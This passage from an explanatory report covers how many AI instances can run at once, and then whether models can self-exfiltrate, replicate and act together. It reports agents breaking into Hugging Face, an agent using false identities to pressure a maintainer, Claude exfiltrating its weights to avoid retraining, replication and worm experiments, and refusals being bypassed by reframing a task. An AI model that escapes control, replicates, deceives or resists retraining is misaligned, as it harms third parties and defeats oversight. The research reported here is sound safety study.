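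Steinhardt thought Karnofsky's figure was somewhat high, and would have expected about 18 million years of work from a run of 10^30 FLOP. The formula for compute per token in the previous section gives a similar result. At 20 training tokens per parameter, such a run produces a model that needs 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP per token, so Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP per second would generate only about half a token each second. At Steinhardt's figure for human speed, 500 tokens a minute, the total comes to 21 million years. To get 300 million years of work from a model that works like today's, its developer would have to train it on about 28 quadrillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

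A third estimate starts from hardware already in service. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million "digital workers", for tasks its models could do at the time. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens the models generate a day. It assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 GPUs for inference, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message counts, and combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

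Epoch AI then had to decide how many tokens equal a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. This choice affects the result more than any other step, changing it more than thirtyfold. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval was 400,000 to about 300 million workers.

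A digital worker is not the same as an instance. If 7 million workers account for 19 trillion tokens a day, each uses about 2.7 million, which is as much as three instances produce at 10 tokens a second around the clock. Dividing compute by the needs of a human brain gives yet another answer. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's inference chips could support only about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of its own estimate. (The article calls the difference 500-fold, which doesn't fit its figures.)

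Even 7 million workers would add little to a world workforce hundreds of times as large, but they would greatly expand AI research, as the leading AI companies have on the order of 10,000 employees by Epoch AI's count. The comparison holds only to the extent that the models can do the work.

### Speed against number

Some forecasts estimate how fast the copies could run as well as how many there could be. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency before then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.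 He expects clusters to reach the necessary size by about 2027.

Faster instances use compute faster, so fewer can run at once. Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run at five times human speed, and wrote that they could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. If training lasted 1.2 years, as he assumed elsewhere, finishing that quickly would take six times as many chips as the training run. The training cluster alone could run 1.5 million instances at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed.

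Speeding up each instance further takes disproportionately more hardware. Under Steinhardt's rule, an operator can make each instance k² times as fast by spreading it over more GPUs, but total output falls by a factor of k. An instance sped up 25 times therefore needs as much hardware as 125 at the original speed. The hardware that runs 300,000 instances at five times human speed would run only 2,400 at 125 times human speed.

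Measurements on newer chips also show that a GPU handles fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that an Nvidia B300 GPU handled 1,779 tokens a second when each user received 50 tokens a second. The best result in any configuration was 15,868 tokens a second, though part of that difference comes from other software and lower numerical precision. Both figures include prompt tokens. In the test at 50 tokens a second per user, prompts were eight times as long as answers, so the GPU generated only about 200 tokens a second, enough for four users.

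### Fleets in use

DeepSeek's figures for February 2025 imply an average of about 93,000 streams at a time, on about 1,800 GPUs. Demand varied through the day, and at night the company moved some servers to research and training. The streams were mostly separate people's requests, so few of them were related.

In September 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform. If each needed as much hardware as one of DeepSeek's streams, about 600 GPUs could run them all. The real number is probably much higher, because research agents work with long contexts and Anthropic's models are likely to need more compute than DeepSeek-V3.

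Single projects use far fewer instances. In July 2026, AI agents ported the codebase of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. They used about 50 workflows, each a sequence of steps. Porting suits parallel work unusually well because agents can convert many parts of a program separately and test the new version against the old one.

### What a thousand instances add to one task

A thousand instances can do a thousand unrelated tasks in the time one instance takes to do one. They can't usually finish a single task a thousand times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the formula for this limit. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and n instances divide the rest equally, the task gets done faster by a factor of

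1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If 10% of the work is sequential, 10 instances finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 instances 9.2 times and 1,000 instances 9.9 times. The speedup always stays below 10 times because adding instances doesn't shorten the sequential part. If only 1% is sequential, 1,000 instances are 91 times as fast as one.

The formula overestimates the speedup because it leaves out coordination. Suppose each additional instance adds messages, meetings and merging equal to 0.1% of the original task, and this extra work can't run in parallel. If 10% of the original task is also sequential, the fastest team has about 30 instances and works about six times as fast as one. A team of 1,000 would take longer than one instance alone.

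Faster instances also shorten the sequential part of a task, so a few fast instances can finish it sooner than many slow ones. By Steinhardt's rule, the hardware that runs 1,000 ordinary instances could instead run eight that are 25 times as fast. The eight would produce only a fifth as much text in total, but on a task that is 10% sequential they would finish about 118 times as fast as one ordinary instance, compared with 9.9 times for the thousand. This works only if the sequential part consists of thinking. A chemical reaction or a long test run takes the same time however fast the model is, and Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit a fast model.

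Steinhardt similarly concluded that such a model would most change work that needs no slow or costly experiments and that people can either divide in advance into subtasks the model does reliably or score automatically. His main example was mathematics, which needs only thinking and writing, and where people can tell when a theorem has been proved.

### When teams beat a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much teams of agents gain over a single agent. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, first as a single agent and then in teams of up to four. The teams had the same tools, prompts and total limit on reasoning steps as the single agent, so each team member had fewer steps.

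The researchers compared four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the work in rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The table shows the best and worst team for each set of tasks. The changes are relative, so the first means average success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

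| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Research on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
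| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. Teams helped mainly when their members could work separately. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined the results. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and looked at fewer of them.

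In the video game Minecraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's agents spent some of their effort messaging each other, whereas the single agent spent that effort on the task.

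Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the office tasks were a partial exception. This suggests that teams lose their advantage on a given task as models improve, but better models also make it possible to take on harder tasks, at which a single agent still often fails. The newest models in the main tests were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the threshold may differ for current models.

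The software-repair and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per setting, so differences of a few percent in these tests could be due to chance. A statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations of AI model, team and task set explained less than 40% of the variation in performance on combinations it had not seen, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of them.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on steps, so their tests compare how well each uses a fixed budget. They don't show whether a larger budget would improve the result or produce it sooner, which may matter more to an operator with idle GPUs that could run more copies. Because of coordination, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance, depending on the kind of team.

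*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports on larger teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams, while total use kept growing as teams got larger. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not be the one that finishes soonest or produces the best software.

### Repeated sampling

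Instances can also work on the same task without any coordination, as they do in repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts include a correct one 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always do. The attempts can all run at once without anyone dividing the problem into parts, so the method suits a model that is easy to copy and cheap to run.

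But instances with the same weights tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would solve just under half the set, and further attempts would hardly help. If every problem were equally hard, with the same average success rate of 5%, a hundred attempts at each would solve more than 99% of them.

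The operator also has to recognise the correct answer. Picking one of a thousand attempts at random is no better than making a single attempt. Voting is one way to choose. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of five agents reached 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and they credit voting with correcting individual errors. But voting works only when the correct answer is the most common one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 50% share the same mistake, a large vote is almost certain to select the mistake. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the independent teams had no vote or other check, and they did worst on five of the six sets of tasks.

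An automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, avoids the problems of voting, but it has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose that 1% of attempts are correct, and that the tests pass every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the programs that pass will be wrong. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, about 90% of the programs that pass will be wrong. Making more attempts increases the number of programs that pass but doesn't change these proportions, so the operator needs a better test to benefit from the extra attempts.

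## Can a model copy itself and keep running without permission?

A developer can start another copy of its model whenever it has spare GPUs. A model copying itself without permission would have to get access to its own weights, move them, find machines that can run them, and keep those machines running. In tests since 2025, AI agents have completed most of these steps. But the agents that copied their own weights were all small open-weight models, and researchers had made the machines in those tests easy to break into.

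### Escape, replication, theft and break-ins

Self-exfiltration is when a model moves its own weights, without permission, to a machine its developer does not control. In a 2023 post, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Jan Leike, who then co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wanted developers to measure whether their models could do this, because once a model can, the developer's control depends on the model not using that ability.

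In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains machines and starts working copies of itself on them, and those copies repeat the process, all without human help. A model could exfiltrate itself once and never replicate, while an open-weight model could replicate without exfiltration because anyone can already download its weights.

People can also steal weights, and a stolen copy is just as far outside the developer's control. But thieves usually have bank accounts, identity documents and computers that they can use to run the model, while a model acting alone starts with none of these.

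An agent can also act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, while its weights stay where they are. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full administrative control of one.

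In tests by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, built by scientists linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

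The developer can end such an episode by switching the model off, but that would not stop a copy on someone else's machine. Engineers have contained the incidents so far by switching the model off, according to a TechCrunch report that Albeu, an Albanian news site, relayed in early December 2026.

News reports often call all of these events "rogue AI". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut wrote in October that the first two had already happened, citing the Hugging Face attack as his main example, and that the other two were still hypothetical but perhaps not far off. Voluntary guidance from American security agencies that month instead defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight without direction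 from an operator or an attacker. This definition includes a break-in by an agent whose weights stay where they are, but not a worm that a criminal launches on purpose.

### What a lasting copy needs

The obstacles differ greatly between a small open-weight model and a closed frontier model. The table compares Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a typical closed model.

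| The copy needs | Qwen3.6-27B | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Anyone can download them | The developer keeps them secret |
| Transfer | 27 to 54 GB | A terabyte or more, if it resembles the largest open models |
| Hardware | One Nvidia A100 GPU | A few dozen GPUs, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Money, at rental prices | About $9,000 to $18,000 a year | About $0.8 to $1.3 million a year |

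The rents are calculated from prices in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which gives $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $5 to $8 an hour for two of the newer H100s. The frontier model's rent is based on an assumed 36 H100s. There is no rent for a copy on hijacked machines, but it lasts only until the owner notices.

An instance of a closed model normally has no access to its weights, which sit on servers that its tools can't reach. To copy its weights out, it would have to break into its developer's systems. A small open model doesn't have to do this, which is one reason it is much easier to test.

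A copy also has to keep running after it is installed. Owners restart and replace machines, rental contracts expire, and software fails. To last for months or years, a copy would need to repair itself or move to other machines before it loses its hardware.

A rogue copy would find it hard to pay its GPU rent through legitimate work. If one instance on an A100 writes 30 tokens a second, the rent alone comes to $9 to $19 per million tokens, while Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens for a far larger model. The copy could lower its costs by batching requests as Mistral does, but only if it found enough paying work to fill the batch. Fraud and stolen compute are more plausible ways for it to support itself, because they don't require competing with companies like Mistral.

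### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *RepliBench*, the first large set of tests for autonomous replication. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. The tests simulate outside services where possible, so an agent can try to rent a server without dealing with a real company.

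In one task family, called Recursive Replication, an agent must create and deploy copies of itself across a network, and each copy must then do the same. Models did well at obtaining compute, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website. They did worse at getting a copy to run and at keeping access to the machine. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models in their paper posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

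The best of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a "pass@10" rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance per attempt is enough to reach 50%. Pass@10 is a sensible measure if failures have no consequences, but a failed intrusion or a rejected identity document may alert someone.

Tests of individual steps are also weak evidence that an agent can complete the whole chain. An agent that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time gets through all ten only 35% of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes. UK AISI points out that even success on every component would not guarantee replication from start to finish. The institute has since found that performance on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

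### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole chain in May 2026. In each run, a GPU server hosted two simulated machines. One ran the agent, and the other ran a website with a single security flaw. The prompt specified which machine to attack, but not what the flaw was. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer a model's weights and the software around them, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

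The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models, Claude and GPT, ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B. The results for Claude and GPT therefore show how well a frontier model can install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into, not whether it can exfiltrate itself.

| Model | Weights installed | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
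|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
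| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 | 0% of 25 | 0% of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 13% of 31 | 13% of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

The published percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it more than doubles the figures for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B. Refusals offer limited protection in open models, because describing the task as a competition or a safety test sometimes got around them, and anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

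The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6. This rise drew the most attention, and an outside expert told Live Science that the trajectory was the new part. The whole improvement came after the break-in, in the ordinary technical work of moving a large file and getting a model server to run. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 runs and got a working copy in 29. The target was too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 was any better at breaking in.

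Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved each successful installation of Qwen3.5-122B, restarted it and had it attack a new machine with a different flaw. In the second generation, 10 of 114 runs produced a working copy. In the third, 6 of 94 did, not counting runs where the model refused. Most runs gained control of the target but failed later, often because the agent ran out of context or the transfer timed out.

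In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from one prompt and with no human intervention. A single demonstration can't establish a success rate, but if each hop succeeded 33% of the time, as in the main test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers had rented all four machines, fitted each with a suitable GPU, and arranged for each copy to find the next target.

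The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a public simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of similar targets. In the simulation, Opus makes 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability p, the population multiplies by 1 + p each round. With p at 81% and rounds of 45 minutes, the midpoint of the 30 to 60 minutes Air and colleagues measured, twelve hours allows sixteen rounds, and 1.81^16 is about 13,000.

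Palisade presents 13,000 copies in twelve hours as an upper limit, but Opus 4.6 installed a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of runs. If Opus keeps succeeding in 81% of its attacks and the Qwen copies succeed in 19% of theirs, they would produce about 65 copies in the same twelve hours. To reach 13,000, Opus would have to copy its own weights, which it could not do in the experiment.

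### A worm on a company network

A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited stopped them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a small open-weight model to work out a new attack for each target. They ran it in an isolated network of 33 simulated hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices, which they had seeded with common security flaws.

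In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 hosts and replicated to 20.4, or 62% of the 33-host network. (The paper reports that it exploited 73.8% of hosts, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%.) Its longest chains reached seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. An organisation that takes months to install patches would therefore be open to attack for much of that time.

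Most machines on such a network can't run a language model. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent requests to one of the GPU machines. Many of the 20.4 hosts therefore run instances that share a loaded copy of the weights instead of having their own, much like the customers of a commercial service. The worm can reach cheap devices this way, but those devices depend on a smaller number of GPU machines, which defenders could look for first.

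The model needed only a single GPU, and earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Small models lose track of earlier findings, repeat failed attempts and contain less information about specialised techniques than larger ones. Guan and colleagues compensated with elaborate software that divides the work into phases, stores discoveries and supplies technical information when it is relevant. They have withheld the details to avoid helping criminals.

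In this experiment, people wrote the software for spreading, chose a model to guide it and started it. The model did not decide to escape. The results are therefore better evidence of what a criminal could do with an open model than of whether a model would leave on its own, though an agent that did leave could use similar software. The worm did nothing to hide itself, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features for doing so.

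### Copies on cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models, examined whether a model could spread without data-centre hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the team ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. Each box costs about $55 and has 4 GB of memory, far too little for the whole model. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, each box held two of the model's layers.

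Every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn, and together they reportedly produced 0.39 tokens a second. In a day that comes to

0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 34,000 tokens

or about 25,000 English words. A user of DeepSeek's service would receive as much in under half an hour. To write as many tokens as GPT-5 typically used on an hour's worth of human software work, the boxes would need 3 to 30 days, and their model is much weaker. A copy like this might run unnoticed for a long time, but it could do very little.

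Adding more boxes increases the number of copies but not their speed. Anthropic considered a fleet as large as Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per copy, such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would match only about 40 H100s, or five ordinary GPU servers. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while boxes in different homes would depend on slower internet links. Sotala's botnet estimate left out the same problem.

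A copy that runs slowly also takes longer to reproduce. From the number of tokens the models used to set up inference elsewhere, Anthropic estimated that Gemma running on the boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to do the same, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years, but new copies would share that work. If each Gemma copy made another every 71 to 150 hours and none failed, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, in 50 to 106 days. A conventional worm can spread much faster, reaching tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

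The small models could not yet do this. In a second experiment, an agent had to spread through eight simulated Android devices, copying files and setting up inference on each. The agent did not have to break in, because the team had left an administrative connection open without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence on its own.

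GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on the devices. Like Claude in Palisade's tests, GLM-5.2 could do the work but spread a different model instead of itself.

Anthropic expects this gap to close. It extended the past trend in a general index of AI capability and projected that a model of about 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. But the index may not closely track skill at replication, and a model of that size would still run very slowly on the boxes.

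Palisade's results suggest that hardware and supporting software matter as well as the model's ability. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it installed working copies of itself in a third of runs without a refusal. It copied itself between servers with powerful GPUs, where the supporting software is routine, and Palisade had it hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context. Guan and colleagues gave their small model still more help. A small open model can therefore replicate now if people prepare the software and suitable machines are available, but none has yet done so on cheap devices without such help.

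### Would copies survive outside a laboratory?

Critics of these experiments say first that the targets were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Each of Palisade's targets had one simple flaw and exposed the passwords needed to take over the machine. The targets also lacked the firewalls and monitoring of a well-run company network. In *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold,’* Wright (2026) reports that Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's bug bounty programme, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for marketing. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used two networks joined by a gateway, the researchers had done the break-in and set up inference for the models.

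The researchers concede much of this. Anthropic describes its success rate as an upper bound and a full rogue replicator as theoretical for now. Air and colleagues reply that breaking in is a separate skill that is improving independently, and that they studied what happens afterwards. That is a fair description of their experiment, but it means the 81% can't be used to estimate success against real targets. Real networks also vary in how well they are protected. Kimwolf reached two million devices without an AI model, because many cheap devices have hardly any protection.

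But those devices are poorly suited to running a model, and machines with good GPUs are much rarer. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They gave their agents the target's address, so they did not test whether the agents could find such servers themselves. They expect this to become easier as capable models get smaller and more servers have GPUs.

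Moving the weights can also reveal a copy. Qwen3.5-122B takes about 119 GB, and a sudden transfer of that size, followed by heavy GPU use, is easy to see if someone is looking. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that their agents used several methods, so defenders can't watch for just one. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, compared with less than an hour to make a copy. Their argument is strongest for a small model on an AI company's servers. A TV box that downloads several gigabytes and exchanges data with 14 others day and night is much more conspicuous, at least to the internet provider.

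Detection matters because a population of copies grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. If each copy succeeds in making another with probability p per round, and defenders remove each copy with probability q, the population grows when

(1 + p)(1 − q) > 1

At a success rate of 33%, defenders have to remove a quarter of the copies each round to stop the growth, and at 6%, about one in eighteen. They have very little time to do this if a round takes under an hour, but a real chance if it takes several days.

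When internet providers cut off and notified customers whose home devices belonged to the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If a self-copying model doubled its number of copies every 150 hours, that number would grow less than fivefold in 14 days, and an equally thorough clean-up would shrink it. If the number doubled every 71 hours, it would grow about 27-fold and outpace the clean-up.

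A copy that rents servers avoids the risks of hijacking them, but it has to pay and sometimes has to pass identity checks. Models tested on RepliBench had trouble with these checks and with keeping copies running, as Albeu notes. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether rogue agents could earn money, acquire hardware and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It calculated that agents that captured 5% of the market for business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it thought shell companies could probably get past basic identity checks.

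METR's analysis assumed that agents could do all of this competently for long periods. Nobody has tested fraud, shell companies and hidden servers together. The revenue would more than cover the hardware, since $100 million a year would rent about 3,000 to 4,500 H100s at Air and colleagues' prices. But the fraud would also draw attention from banks and police, and the agents would have to compete with human criminals. Anthropic mentions similar routes, including models tricking people out of compute credits and breaking into data centres, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

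For a closed frontier model, the most likely place for an unauthorised copy may be its own developer's data centre. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in systems already built to run powerful models. The weights are nearby, the GPUs are suitable, and no one asks for payment or proof of identity. A large transfer between internal servers would also attract less attention than one to the outside. The copy would still depend on the company's hardware, so the company could shut it down if it found it.

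Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much less confident that present barriers will hold. In a September 2026 essay quoted by IBTimes UK, he wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, misaligned like the one at Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet. None of the four sets of experiments supports a forecast of that scale. But a persistent botnet would not require copied weights, because agents could leave conventional malware on the machines they enter, and it would keep running after the developer switched the model off.

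### Would a model try?

The tests described so far measure what agents can do when told to replicate. The evidence on whether a model would try without such an instruction comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took opportunities to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite a test by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and faced pressure to keep a service running.

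UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as models became much better at it. The Hugging Face agents were working on an evaluation task when they broke into other people's systems. Neither observation rules out self-exfiltration, because copying itself elsewhere could help an agent with almost any long task. Air and colleagues expect the risk to grow as companies train models to work independently for longer, since an agent that survives and controls more resources can get more done.

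Developers, however, have given autonomous replication less weight in their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved it to a research category in 2025, so it no longer determines whether the company may release a model.

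## Do instances of one model act together?

Instances of one model have the same weights, so they tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways, even without contact or a common aim. For example, a thousand instances could make the same error in a thousand separate spreadsheets. To communicate, instances also need a channel that carries text between them, and to pursue a shared goal, each must work towards the same result, even if that sometimes hinders its own task. Instances that work together often behave differently because they have different roles, such as searching and checking.

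### Correlated faults

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 instances for a day, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving, for example by deleting a user's files against instructions. On average 10 will misbehave, whether or not their behaviour is correlated. If the instances are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance that more than 50 misbehave is less than one in a billion billion. If they are fully correlated, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

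The two cases also differ in how much warning the developer gets. If instances fail independently, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one misbehaves on the first day, and the developer can look for the cause while the damage is small. If their failures are fully correlated, the developer probably sees nothing wrong for weeks, and then every instance fails at once. Testing more instances helps only if the fault appears at random. If a particular input triggers it, a thousand runs of a test that lacks this input will all pass.

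Real instances fall somewhere in between. For n instances that each misbehave with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number that misbehave is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

In the example, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1, and 99 when ρ is 1, so even a weak correlation makes the total much less predictable. A correlation of about 0.1 could arise if, on one day in ten, all the instances read the same misleading document and each then had a 10% chance of misbehaving. The average would still be 10 a day, but about 100 instances would misbehave on those days and few or none on the others.

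Correlation also makes one instance less effective at checking another. If a worker misbehaves in 1% of cases and an independent checker misses a tenth of those, misbehavior gets through in 0.1% of cases. If the checker has exactly the same blind spots as the worker, that rises to 1%.

Using a different model as the checker may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models, even when the models came from different developers.

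### The homogeneity argument

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be much alike. He was most interested in whether they will be equally well aligned, that is, whether their aims will match what people want from them equally closely.

In his argument, training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer can afford to run many copies of its first advanced model. He therefore expects the developer to adapt that model to new uses instead of training others. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the model than to train their own. Competitors, such as governments worried about depending on another state's AI, will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will then use the first model to help build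 the next, which will probably be about as well aligned as the first. Less careful developers will start only once training is cheap, and by then the leading systems will be far ahead of theirs.

If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist side by side, so people can't rely on the aligned ones to restrain the others. Systems that are built alike, often with the same weights, should also cooperate easily. The alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical because later systems will probably share it.

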